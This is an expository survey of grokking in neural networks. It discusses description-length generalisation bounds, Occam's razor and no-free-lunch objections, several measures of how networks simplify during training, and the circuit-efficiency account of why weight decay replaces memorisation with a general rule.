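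The bound on test error makes this precise. Write $\hat{R}(h)$ for the share of training examples that a rule $h$ gets wrong and $R(h)$ for its error rate on fresh examples from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about random samples, limits the chance that one fixed rule looks better in training than it is:

$$P\big(R(h) > \hat{R}(h) + \varepsilon\big) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

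where $n$ is the number of training examples. For many rules, the chance that at least one of them misleads us is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. We can fix a total risk $\delta$, say 1%, and divide it among the rules in any way we like, so long as we do it before seeing the data. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) gives each rule a share $\delta P(h)$, where the weights $P(h)$ add up to 1.

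To favour short rules, set $P(h) = 2^{-K(h)}$, where $K(h)$ is the rule's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a rule's share of the risk. (These weights add up to at most 1 if no description is also the beginning of a longer one.) Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to $2^{-K(h)}\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound holds for every rule at once, so it holds for whichever rule training finds. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses the bound in this form, and *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) derives it for arbitrary weights.

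The table below applies it to addition modulo 113, with $\delta = 0.01$ and no training errors.

| Training pairs | Length of lookup table (bits) | Error bound, lookup table | Error bound, 500-bit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 682 | 1.54 | 1.33 |
| 500 | 3,410 | 1.54 | 0.59 |
| 3,830 | 26,100 | 1.54 | 0.21 |
| 10,215 | 69,700 | 1.54 | 0.13 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound of 1.54 guarantees nothing. More data doesn't help the lookup table, because its length grows in proportion to $n$ and the two cancel. The rule stays at 500 bits, so its bound falls as $n$ grows. With 3,830 pairs, any solution that fits them all and takes fewer than about 10,850 bits to describe has a guarantee better than random guessing.

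The bound of 0.21 is loose, because the true error of the addition rule is zero. For a rule that makes no training errors, a sharper version drops the square root and the factor of 2, which lowers the bound to 0.09. "Fresh examples" here also means pairs from the whole table, including those used in training. If all the errors fall in the held-out 70%, an overall error of 0.21 means a held-out error of 0.31. The bound is also only an upper limit, so it cannot rank two solutions. A solution with a long description may still generalise well, although the bound gives no reason to expect it.

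### Short in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the single bit 1 stands for the memorised table. The table's error bound would then be 0.03, far lower than the rule's.

The trick breaks the requirement to fix the weights before seeing the data. Assigning the shortest name to that particular table in advance would have taken a lucky guess, with odds of about 1 in $2^{26{,}100}$. But the requirement is only about timing, so a strange language chosen in advance gives guarantees just as valid as those from a natural one.

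This is a reason to doubt that short rules are special in themselves. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, traces the objection to Judea Pearl, who pointed out in 1978 that the results depend on how many hypotheses are considered, not on what they are like. If we list $2^{500}$ random tables before training and weight them equally, each table gets the same guarantee as a 500-bit program. Daniel Herrmann made a similar point in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which selects from a small set of deliberately complicated hypotheses.

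The list of random tables almost certainly doesn't contain one that fits. For a given set of 3,830 training answers, the chance that at least one table on the list matches them all is about 1 in $2^{25{,}600}$. The short programs include addition, which does match. So short programs have the advantage in this example because one of them fits the data, and that depends on the data as much as on simplicity.

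The invariance theorem is the usual defence against the charge that the choice of language is arbitrary. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other with a translator, so the two measures of complexity differ by at most the translator's length. That constant is negligible for very large objects, but it can matter for something as small as an addition table. If the translator took 10,000 bits, the 500-bit rule could need 10,500 bits in the other language, which would raise its bound from 0.21 to 0.98. Shaw and colleagues warn that such guarantees become informative only when the complexity of the data is much larger than the constant.

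It isn't obvious what we should describe when we ask how simple a neural network is. One option is the function it computes. If the network answers all 12,769 sums correctly, this function is addition modulo 113, whatever the weights are, and a 160-bit program can compute it. In this sense the generalising solution is simple because the researchers chose a task with a short rule, and no measurement could show otherwise. Networks that use the Clock method and networks that use the Pizza method are equally simple, because they compute the same function.

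The other option is to describe the weights. By this measure, the proposal that grokking is a move to a simpler solution could turn out to be false. The network that Power and colleagues trained on division has 400,000 parameters. Storing them at 32 bits each would take 12.8 million bits, over 400 times as much as a table of the network's training answers. The bound is useless at that length and can help only if the weights can be described in far fewer bits, so researchers try to compress trained networks before applying it.

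### Short rules can be wrong

The bound assumes that the training examples are a random sample of the cases we care about. Suppose we instead trained only on the 6,441 pairs whose sum is below 113. The rule $a + b$ is correct on all of these pairs and shorter than $(a+b)$ modulo 113, but it is wrong on the remaining 6,328. Preferring the shorter rule would therefore lead us to the wrong one, and more data of the same kind would not correct the mistake.

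*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that this is a common problem outside toy tasks. If a hard problem has gone unsolved for decades, a very simple solution probably relies on some superficial feature of the training examples, and it may still pass a test on held-out data from the same source. The paper therefore advises distrusting simple solutions in such cases. Grokking experiments mostly avoid the problem by choosing the training pairs at random from a complete table, but the argument from simplicity is weaker for messier data.

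### Must the world be simple?

The no-free-lunch theorems raise a broader objection. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible ways of labelling the data, every learning method does only as well as guessing on unseen examples. In the table for addition modulo 113, if every way of filling the blanks is equally likely, a learner that prefers short rules and one that prefers long rules both get 1 in 113 right on average. A preference for simplicity can therefore help only if the problems we actually meet tend to have simple answers.

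Goldblum and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that it isn't relevant to real data. Treating all labellings as equally likely amounts to assuming that the data are almost certainly random noise. For example, fewer than 1 in $2^{86{,}000}$ of the possible 113-by-113 tables can be described in 500 bits or less. Real datasets are very different. The team used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and spreadsheet-like data, and for both, the compressed labels were generally much smaller than the originals, even counting the network and the decompression program.

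They also give more surprising evidence that the same preference for simplicity works across unrelated subjects. They rearranged spreadsheet data on topics such as airline delays and clicks on adverts into small images, then trained image-recognition networks on them. These networks are built to exploit relationships between neighbouring pixels, which is of no use here. The networks still generalised well, and a bound based on their compressed size accounted for most of their performance. The team also found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Untrained versions of the older GPT-2, with random weights, also favoured repetitive sequences over irregular ones.

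This is a good reply to anyone who cites the theorems as proof that general-purpose learning is impossible. It is less convincing as a justification of Occam's razor, because it depends on inferring from past problems that future ones will be simple too. There may also be a selection effect, since people tend to collect data on questions they expect to be able to answer.

Sterkenburg (2026), in a second paper with the same main title, tries to avoid the circularity by defending the preference for simplicity as a strategy rather than a belief about the world. The mathematics concerns sets of hypotheses, ordered by how flexibly they can fit data. Favouring the less flexible sets gives a much stronger guarantee if one of them contains a good hypothesis, and a slightly weaker one if none does. In an example with 100 nested sets, the preference roughly halves the error term for the 25th. A learner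 can also tell whether the strategy has worked from the training error and the complexity of the hypothesis it had to choose.

The description-length bound also holds in a world of pure noise, but it would be of no use there, because no short rule would fit the training data. The probability that any 500-bit rule fits 3,830 random answers is below 1 in $2^{25{,}600}$. Someone who finds such a rule therefore doesn't need to assume that this particular table is simple, because the fit is strong evidence that it is. They need the assumption about the world earlier, to justify expecting that a short rule exists and is worth looking for.

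Researchers chose the rule for modular addition, so we don't have to assume that a simple rule underlies the data. This makes the task well suited to studying how networks find simple solutions, but poorly suited to judging how often such solutions exist.

### Three separate claims

Discussions of grokking often conflate the claims that simpler solutions generalise better, that training tends to produce simpler solutions, and that grokking is the moment when a network switches to a simpler solution. These claims need different evidence, since the first could be true without the second, and the second without the third.

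The bound supports the claim that simpler solutions generalise better, provided that the training examples are a random sample, the measure of simplicity is chosen before seeing the data, and the solution fits the training data. It applies however the solution was found, so it would still hold if the optimiser always ended at the lookup table.

Whether training prefers simpler solutions depends on the network and the optimiser. The best evidence that it does comes from Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025). *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* studies functions that give a yes or no answer for each of 128 possible inputs. There are $2^{128}$ such functions, and their number roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so a function picked at random is almost certainly complicated. But the probability that a network with random weights computes a given function falls with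 complexity about as fast as the number of functions rises, so simple and complicated functions have similar total probabilities.

Mingard and colleagues then weakened this preference by starting the networks from much larger random weights. They trained both versions on 64 of the inputs until neither made any training errors, and tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker preference did significantly worse when the target function was simple. Both did badly on very complicated targets, as expected from the no-free-lunch theorems. The experiment is persuasive because the researchers changed the preference and measured the effect on generalisation, whereas earlier work had mostly shown that the two were correlated.

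But it does not settle the matter for grokking. The team examined each network when it first reached zero training error, and at that point a network that later groks has a solution that fails on held-out examples. If networks have a built-in preference for simple functions, it evidently isn't always strong enough to determine which solution they find first.

Training sometimes misses a short solution altogether. Shaw and colleagues built a compact transformer by hand for an algorithmic task and designed a training objective that rewards short descriptions. The hand-built solution scored well on this objective and generalised strongly, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find anything like it. Another example is the operation $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, which Power and colleagues' networks only memorised. As a Python function it takes 28 characters, or 224 bits.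 With 95% of the table used for training, the bound guarantees that this function has an error rate below 10%, yet training did not find it. Either the function is not simple when expressed in a transformer's weights, or it is simple and training could not find it in time. We can't tell which from the bound. Weight decay is the most obvious way to make training favour simple solutions, but it favours a small weight norm, which is not the same as a short description.

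The claim that grokking is the moment of the switch could be false even if the other two claims are true. A network might become simpler gradually during the long plateau, with test accuracy jumping only near the end of the change. The slow growth of the rotation circuit in Nanda's networks suggests this. A network might also become simpler only after it generalises, or generalise without becoming simpler at all. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to measure the complexity of the weights throughout training, as DeMoss and colleagues did by compressing saved copies of their networks.

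## Does a network measurably become simpler when it generalises?

Transformers trained with weight decay become simpler around the time they generalise, by nearly every measure researchers have tried. But the measures fall at different times, some also fall in networks that never generalise, and at least one kind of network generalises without any clear simplification. Nobody can calculate the length of a network's shortest description, so each measure is a stand-in for it, and the result depends partly on which kind of simplicity is measured.

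### Compressing the weights

An obvious test is to compress the weights saved at intervals during training and compare the file sizes. When DeMoss and colleagues did this with bzip2, a standard compression program, the compressed size hardly changed from start to finish. Much of what a trained weight stores is noise from the random starting values and the randomness of training, and noise doesn't compress.

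They therefore threw away detail first, as a JPEG file throws away detail that the eye would miss. For each saved copy of the network, the procedure was to:

1. approximate each weight matrix as a sum of a few simple patterns, if this takes less space;
2. round the remaining numbers to multiples of a fixed step;
3. measure the training loss again, and reject the result if the loss has changed by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$;
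4. compress whatever is left with bzip2.

Each pattern in step 1 is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. A 128 by 512 matrix holds 65,536 numbers, but if 13 patterns reproduce it well enough, only about 8,300 numbers are needed. Different step sizes and numbers of patterns were then tried to find the smallest acceptable file. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by simpler methods.

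The main results used a generous tolerance of 1, which lets a training loss near zero rise to about 1. At that loss, the correct answer typically has a probability of 37%, compared with less than 1% from guessing among 113 answers. Changing the tolerance changed the sizes but not the shape of the curves.

The team trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. In regularised networks, the compressed size rose during memorisation and fell as the network generalised. Without regularisation, it stayed high and the networks never generalised. The simplification proposal predicts this pattern.

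The size of a compressed file is only an upper limit on the network's complexity, though. If the file shrinks, the network may have become simpler in general or only in a way that this method can exploit. When the team skipped step 1 and used only rounding, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall disappeared for networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction.

The files are also too large to explain the test accuracy. The addition networks had 2,554 training pairs. With that many pairs, a network would have to fit into about 900 bytes, or roughly one bit for every 30 weights, for the error bound given earlier to guarantee better accuracy than guessing. None of the networks was small enough for the bound to be useful.

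*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) uses a different estimate of the weights' complexity. This estimate also tracks generalisation, and it rises when a network starts to overfit.

### Counting directions

Each pattern in a matrix picks up its input along one direction and ignores the rest, so researchers also speak of the number of directions a matrix uses, or its rank. The exact rank of a trained matrix says little, because noise gives every direction some strength. Effective rank allows for this by weighting the directions. If $\bar\sigma_i$ is the share of the total strength that belongs to direction $i$, then

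$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \ln \bar\sigma_i\Big)$$

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the strength and three others have 1% each, the effective rank is 1.18. In experiments by DeMoss and colleagues, effective rank fell at generalisation in regularised networks but stayed close to its maximum in unregularised ones.

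The rotation method should produce low-rank embeddings, because it needs only two directions for each frequency. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (Mehendale and Chopra, 2026) found close agreement with this prediction in one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 97. The embeddings used about four frequencies, and the transformers kept their test accuracy when only the eight or so strongest embedding directions remained.

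They also counted how many directions of each matrix a network needed to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values. Three thousand steps before test accuracy reached 95%, the count was between 27 and 53, depending on the matrix. Three thousand steps after, it was between 9 and 14. Most of this drop happened while the network was removing its memorised answers, the phase Nanda and colleagues called cleanup.

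The study also has a control that the compression experiments lacked. Seven transformers trained with weight decay memorised the training set but never generalised. Six had weaker decay than the main runs, and one had the same. After the first 4,000 steps, the effective rank of the weights feeding their neurons fell by 15% to 23%, compared with about 60% in the networks that grokked. Weight decay therefore lowers rank somewhat even without generalisation, but most of the fall accompanies generalisation.

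A simpler network in the same study generalised without narrowing. It had one hidden layer and no embedding, and was trained to minimise squared error. Reproducing its outputs to within 10% required 122 of 128 directions both shortly before it generalised and once its test accuracy was perfect, and 127 at the end of training. It spread its weights over most of the 48 available frequencies, much like the networks without an embedding that McCracken and colleagues studied. So generalisation doesn't require low rank, even on modular addition.

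Counting the directions needed to preserve this network's test accuracy would have suggested the opposite. That count fell from 110 to 65 because the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one grew more than fourfold, so researchers could delete more of the network before any answer changed.

Rank can also describe the activity in a layer instead of its weights. *Deep Grokking* (Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi, 2024) trained networks with up to 12 layers to recognise handwritten digits and measured feature rank, the number of directions in which a layer's activity varies by more than a small threshold. With few training images, feature rank began to fall as test accuracy began its late rise. With 7,000 images, test accuracy in the deeper networks rose in two stages. Feature rank fell at the start of training, rose during the first stage and fell again during the second, so the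 first improvement came with rising complexity. Neither stage was visible in the weight norm.

Rank can also fall without weight decay. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that low-rank solutions generally did not develop without it, but in networks trained on 90% of the data with no weight decay, generalisation still coincided with the lowest effective rank.

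### Counting linear pieces

A network whose neurons replace negative totals with zero divides its inputs into regions and acts as a single linear function within each. Inside a region, equal steps in the input produce equal steps in the output. Counting the regions is one way to measure how complicated the function is. *Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) extended this idea to networks with smooth neurons, which have no sharp boundaries between regions.

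The linear mapping number estimates how many groups the inputs form, based on how close to linear the network is between them. Each pair of inputs gets a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the output follows a straight line as the input moves from one to the other in 20 equal steps. An entropy formula like the one for effective rank then converts the scores for all pairs into the linear mapping number. If the inputs fall into three equal groups, with scores of 1 inside each group and 0 between groups, the linear mapping number is 3.

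The team trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, on combining reorderings of four objects, and on a task with binary numbers. On all three, the linear mapping number fell between memorisation and generalisation, which for addition was between about step 200 and step 7,600. It fell roughly in proportion to the test loss, but the weight norm did not.

For addition, the pattern appeared only when Liu and colleagues measured from the first hidden layer to the output. When they started from the embedding or the second hidden layer, the value levelled off soon after memorisation. They give a reason for each case, but it would be hard to know in advance which layer to use in an unfamiliar network. An untrained network is close to linear and also has a low value, so a low value alone doesn't show that a network has generalised.

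In the binary-number task, the network received two five-digit binary numbers and had to output a 1 wherever their digits differed, an operation called XOR. After test accuracy had reached 100%, the linear mapping number unexpectedly rose from 15 to 20 before falling again. The team suggests that these values reflect two ways of handling each pair of digits. A network that treats the four possible pairs, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), separately has 20 cases across the five positions, while one that treats (0,1) and (1,0) as the same has 15.

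The numbers closely match this explanation, but nobody has looked inside the network to check it. If it is right, the network switched for a while to a more complicated solution after it had generalised, perhaps because it could not yet treat the two mixed pairs exactly the same way.

Local complexity, a related measure by Humayun and colleagues, is the density of a network's linear regions. According to *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), it falls, rises and falls again in examples of grokking, but its settings need tuning for each type of network.

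### Room around a solution

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures simplicity by how precisely the weights have to be set. Suppose a network has reached a solution, and we allow any nearby setting of the weights whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. These settings occupy some volume $V(\varepsilon)$. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the volume shrinks like

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\ln \varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

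where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, $c$ is a constant, and $m$ is a whole number that has a much smaller effect. A few small cases show what $\lambda$ measures.

| Loss near the solution | Volume | $\lambda$ | Shrinkage when $\varepsilon$ falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| $w^4$ | $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 3.2-fold |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 | 100-fold |
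| $w_1^2$ ($w_2$ has no effect) | proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 10-fold |

Each weight that must be set precisely adds 1/2 to $\lambda$. A weight that has no effect adds nothing, and one adds something in between if the loss is very flat around its best value. Many changes to a network's weights don't change its outputs, so $\lambda$ is smaller than half the number of weights.

A solution has a shorter description when more of the nearby weight settings work about as well, because its weights can be specified with fewer digits. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) makes this precise by proving that networks have a two-part code whose extra length depends on the local learning coefficient.

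The theory also gives a reason to expect simple solutions. Imagine assigning a probability to every setting of the weights, according to how well it fits $n$ training examples, and adding up the probabilities in a region $U$ around a solution $w^*$. The negative logarithm of the total is the region's free energy:

$$F_n(U) = n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \ln n + O(\ln \ln n)$$

Here $L_n$ is the training loss, and lower free energy means higher probability. If two regions fit the data equally well and their coefficients differ by 10, then with 1,000 examples the simpler region is about $1{,}000^{10}$, or $10^{30}$, times as probable, ignoring the smaller terms. It is more probable because far more of its settings fit the data well.

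But training follows one path through the weights and doesn't draw a solution from this distribution, so *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* presents its free-energy account as a hypothesis about transformers, not a proof of how they train.

Researchers estimate the coefficient by moving the weights at random near a solution and measuring how much the loss rises on average. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) reports this estimate throughout training for two-layer networks learning addition modulo 53, averaged over 100 random starts. The coefficient peaked after memorisation, then fell while training accuracy stayed flat and test accuracy climbed. The estimate used only training data, so the change in test accuracy could not have affected it directly.

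Some other results are harder to reconcile with a move to a simpler solution. Wider networks ended with larger coefficients, in proportion to their width, although they all learned the same task. The coefficient can therefore distinguish stages of one network's training, but it does not reliably distinguish networks that generalise from networks that memorise. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) mentions a case on a different task in which a large memorising network had a lower coefficient than a small generalising one.

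Cullen and colleagues' formulas do not show which solution is simpler either. With modulus $p$ and $K$ hidden neurons, they give at most $pK/2$ for memorisation and $K(3p-1)/2$ for the generalising solution. For $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, these come to 27,136 and 80,896, which would make the memorising solution simpler. The comparison is unfair, because the memorisation formula treats the hidden layer's weights as fixed while the generalising formula lets them vary. The generalising value is also a reference point that real networks may fall below. So the evidence for a drop in complexity comes from the measured curves, not the theory.

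Those curves have weaknesses. The absolute values depend on the settings of the random search, so Cullen and colleagues rely only on comparisons made with the same settings. The theory also describes solutions where the loss has reached a minimum, whereas a network's weights are still changing in the middle of training. Early attempts to track the coefficient on modular addition, in 2023, met the objection that its rise might only reflect the falling training loss. That objection is weaker for the coefficient's later fall, when training accuracy is flat, though the loss can still change then.

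The local learning coefficient differs from flatness in the usual sense. Cullen and colleagues also estimated the average curvature of the loss, a measure of sharpness. Curvature and the coefficient rose and fell together until the network had generalised. After that, the coefficient kept falling, so by that measure the network was still getting simpler, but the curvature started to rise. Power and colleagues' early finding that generalising networks lie in flatter regions may therefore depend on when in training one measures flatness.

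### What "phase transition" means

Papers often call grokking a phase transition, a term from physics for a sudden change in a system's state when some condition passes a critical value. Water freezing at 0 °C, for example, is a first-order transition, in which two distinct states compete and one abruptly replaces the other.

The free-energy formula allows something similar when the amount of data changes. Suppose one solution has a coefficient of 100 and an average loss of 0.05, while a second has a coefficient of 150 and a loss of zero. With 1,000 examples, the first solution has the lower free energy, because its smaller coefficient saves $50 \ln n$, or about 345, while its higher loss adds only $0.05n$, or 50. Above about 9,100 examples, the second solution's better fit outweighs its extra complexity, and nearly all the probability moves to it.

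This phase transition happens as the number of examples changes. In grokking, the number of examples stays fixed and the change happens during training, so the formula can predict which solution is more probable but not when training will reach it. For this reason, Cullen and colleagues treat the two questions separately. Lakkapragada tried to connect them by testing whether the drop in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained to add modulo 53, 168 grokked. The relation was in the expected direction but explained little of the variation in timing.

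DeMoss and colleagues use the term "complexity phase transition" loosely, to mean that the network's compressed size rises and then falls during training. This does not show whether the network's internals change suddenly.

### Before, during or after the rise in test accuracy?

The compressed size, the linear mapping number and the local learning coefficient all start to fall after memorisation but before test accuracy is perfect. Closer studies of the timing, using rank and related quantities, have produced conflicting results.

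Studies that measure a network's activity tend to find that the fall in complexity comes before generalisation. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tracked how evenly a transformer's activity was spread over the available directions. Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, used a similar measure in deeper networks without attention and found a much longer gap between the fall and generalisation.

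Studies of the weights tend to find that complexity falls later. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, continued training long after grokking and found that the embedding's effective rank was still falling. In the simpler networks without attention, the effective rank at grokking was three to five times its final value.

| Study | What falls | Test accuracy that counts as generalising | When it falls |
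|---|---|---|---|
| Kazanskii | Spread of activity in the deepest hidden layer | 99.9% | Halves by steps 15,000–25,000; generalisation comes at 250,000–500,000 |
| Truong and colleagues | Spread of activity in the last hidden layer | 99% | Passes a threshold about 1,020 steps before |
| Mehendale and Chopra | Effective rank of the weights feeding the neurons | 95% | Starts about 1,900 steps before; steepest about 900 steps after |
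| Truong | Effective rank of the embedding | 90% | Settles at least 10,000 steps after |

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. A stricter threshold for generalising makes generalisation seem later, and the fall earlier by comparison. The order also depends on whether a study dates the beginning of the fall, its steepest point or its end. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, the fall began before test accuracy reached 95%, but accuracy had already climbed to 34% on average when it began, and had passed 10% in 28 of 29 runs. A fall dated 1,020 steps before 99% accuracy could likewise have come while accuracy was already rising.

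Definitions can't explain gaps as long as Kazanskii's, and the type of network matters too. Truong added layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside a network, to an otherwise unchanged transformer. Without it, 87% of the embedding's compression was complete by the time the network grokked; with it, only 25% was. These results come from only a few runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that the order of events isn't the same in every network that groks.

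### Cause or effect?

To show that simplification causes generalisation, researchers have to change a network's complexity and see whether the timing of grokking changes with it. Even if complexity reliably fell before networks generalised, that wouldn't show that the fall caused the generalisation.

DeMoss and colleagues added a penalty on spectral entropy, the logarithm of effective rank, to the training loss. Networks trained this way grokked and ended up more compressible than networks trained with weight decay alone. But their training also included weight decay, which is enough to produce grokking by itself, and random noise in the weights, so the experiment shows that the combination works but doesn't isolate the effect of lower rank.

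Mehendale and Chopra imposed low rank from the start by writing a weight matrix as the product of two thinner ones. Splitting the matrix this way changes training even when the product can have full rank, so they used a full-rank product as the comparison. The transformer with the full-rank product generalised after 14,100 steps on average. Limiting the weights that feed the neurons to 32 directions made almost no difference, at 14,350 steps. With a limit of 16, only three of five networks generalised, although the finished solution needs just 13. When the limit was on the embedding, only five of 20 networks generalised. Networks may need more directions to find the solution than the finished solution uses.

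Whether low rank appears to speed up grokking depends on the comparison. In the paper's network without attention, generalisation took 12,483 steps with the ordinary matrix, 1,667 with the matrix split in two and no limit on rank, and 4,133 with the split matrix limited to 32 directions. The low-rank version was therefore about three times as fast as the ordinary network but more than twice as slow as the full-rank split version. The paper concludes that compression is "a signature of grokking rather than its cause".

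Kazanskii got the opposite result by penalising activity outside a chosen number of leading directions. On modular addition, networks without the penalty took about 362,000 steps to generalise. When the penalty was switched on at step 2,000, networks with the best settings took about 7,000, 52 times as fast. Switching it on at step 500 or 1,000 gave slower and less reliable results.

The two findings can both be right, because limiting weights from the first step is very different from penalising activity after the network has had time to learn. I also doubt the speed-up comes only from having fewer directions, because the loosest target tested, 64 directions, gave the shortest average time, and targets of eight or fewer were slower. A network can also reduce the penalty by shrinking its activity overall, so the penalty may partly act as another form of weight decay.

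Truong and colleagues tried to block simplification by mixing the network's internal representations of different examples, so that activity could not concentrate in a few directions. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps. When they also held the weight norm to its usual course, the delay grew to about 8,300 steps, so a change in the norm doesn't explain the delay. However, mixing representations could slow learning for other reasons. In networks without attention, activity concentrated in the same way but the networks never generalised, so this kind of simplification is not sufficient for grokking.

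Simplification and generalisation may also share a cause. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that at grokking, weight decay replaces the training loss as the main driver of changes in the network. Runs without weight decay showed neither this shift nor grokking. If weight decay removes memorised answers once the network has learned a general method, it would lower the network's complexity and raise its test accuracy at the same time, without either change causing the other.

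## Why would training replace a solution that already fits the data?

A network that answers every training example correctly can still lower its loss by raising the scores of the right answers, which makes its predictions more confident. Weight decay, meanwhile, pushes its weights to shrink. These two pressures usually conflict, because higher scores require larger weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that grokking results from this conflict. In their account, memorised answers need more weight than a rule to reach the same confidence, so training gradually shifts weight from memorisation to the rule.

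### The price of confidence

Training with weight decay minimises the sum of two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}P^2$$

Here $L_{\text{data}}$ is the usual training loss, $P$ is the weight norm and $\alpha$ is the strength of the decay.

Larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy loss even after the network gets every training answer right. If a network adding modulo 113 gives the right answer a logit 10 higher than every other answer, doubling all the logits cuts its cross-entropy loss from about 0.005 to 0.0000002. But the larger weights that produce these logits raise the weight penalty, so training settles where increasing the logits further would raise the penalty as much as it lowers the cross-entropy loss.

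A circuit's efficiency is the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm. Suppose two circuits both give the right answer a logit 10 higher than any other on every training example, but one has a weight norm of 30 and the other has a norm of 40. The loss on the training data is the same for both, but the weight-decay penalty, which is $\alpha/2$ times the squared norm, is $450\alpha$ for the first and $800\alpha$ for the second. Training can lower the total loss by strengthening the first circuit and weakening the second, without changing any of the model's answers on the training set. If the first circuit implements the general rule, accuracy on held-out examples goes up.

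*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates the idea with a model that has only three weights. The model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$, and its one training example is three 1s with the answer 3. Any weights that add up to 3 fit this example perfectly. If training first arrives at (3, 0, 0), weight decay then moves the weights along the plane of perfect fits to (1, 1, 1), which lowers their squared norm from 9 to 3 and lets the model add any three numbers.

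The same training example also fits the rule "triple the first number". If that were the true rule, (3, 0, 0) would be correct and weight decay would move the model away from it. A preference for small weights helps only when the true rule is also the one that fits the data with the smallest weights.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove that the two stages occur for a wide class of loss functions. When weight decay is very weak, training at first behaves almost as if there were none, and the weights settle where the gradient of the training loss is zero. Much later, they drift towards a smaller norm. Because the proof is so general, it can't establish whether the drift ends at a rule. That would require an argument about how large a weight norm rules and memorised tables each need.

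### Three ingredients and two tables

Varma and colleagues name three ingredients for grokking. The network must be able to fit the training data with either a generalising circuit or a memorising one, the generalising circuit must be more efficient, and the network must learn it more slowly. To test whether these are enough, the team built a simulation that uses two fixed lookup tables with adjustable weights instead of a neural network.

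Both tables give a score of 1 to the right answer on every training example. On held-out examples, the generalising table gives its score to the right answer and the memorising table gives it to a wrong one. The simulation adds them up:

$$\text{logit} = w_G \times (\text{generalising table}) + w_M \times (\text{memorising table})$$

On a training example, the right answer gets a score of $w_G + w_M$, so the fit doesn't depend on which table supplies the score. On a held-out example, the right answer gets $w_G$ and a wrong one gets $w_M$, so the model is correct when $w_G > w_M$.

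At a weight of 1, the generalising table has a norm of 1 and the memorising table has a norm of 2. At a weight of $w$, each norm is $w^{1/\kappa}$ times as large, where $\kappa$ stands in for the depth of a network. (In a simple network with three layers, doubling every parameter doubles the norm but multiplies the output by eight.) The team set $\kappa$ to 1.2.

The tables' weights also grow at different speeds. Each weight is the product of two numbers that gradient descent adjusts separately, and the size of one number determines how fast the other changes. The first number starts at 0 for both tables. The second starts at 1 for the memorising table and 0.005 for the generalising table, so the generalising table's weight begins to grow 40,000 times more slowly.

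| Version | Norm of generalising and memorising tables | Start of the generalising table's second number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 and 2 | 0.005 | Test loss stays high, then falls after the generalising table starts to grow at about step 2,500 |
| Generalising table less efficient | 4 and 2 | 0.005 | Test loss never falls |
| Equal speeds | 1 and 2 | 1 | Test loss falls together with training loss |

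The team did not run a version without a generalising table, but that version would obviously fail on held-out examples, since nothing in it could answer them correctly.

A theorem in the paper gives the circuit weights that minimise the total loss when all circuits produce the same logits on the training set. If $\kappa$ is below 2, every circuit keeps some weight, in proportion to $P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$, where $P$ is its norm at a weight of 1. With $\kappa = 1.2$ the exponent is −3, so a circuit with half the norm of another gets eight times the weight. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit gets all the weight.

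The researchers used the simulation to check the logic, and they chose its penalties and speeds by hand. Real networks might not have these penalties, and the rest of the theory is about why they would.

### Where the cost curves cross

Suppose a network has learned $D$ examples and someone adds one more. If the network already answers the new example correctly, its weights can stay as they are. If it doesn't, the weights have to change, and the new setting can't be more efficient than the old one. If it were, training on the original $D$ examples would already have favoured it. So on average, efficiency should stay level or fall as the dataset grows.

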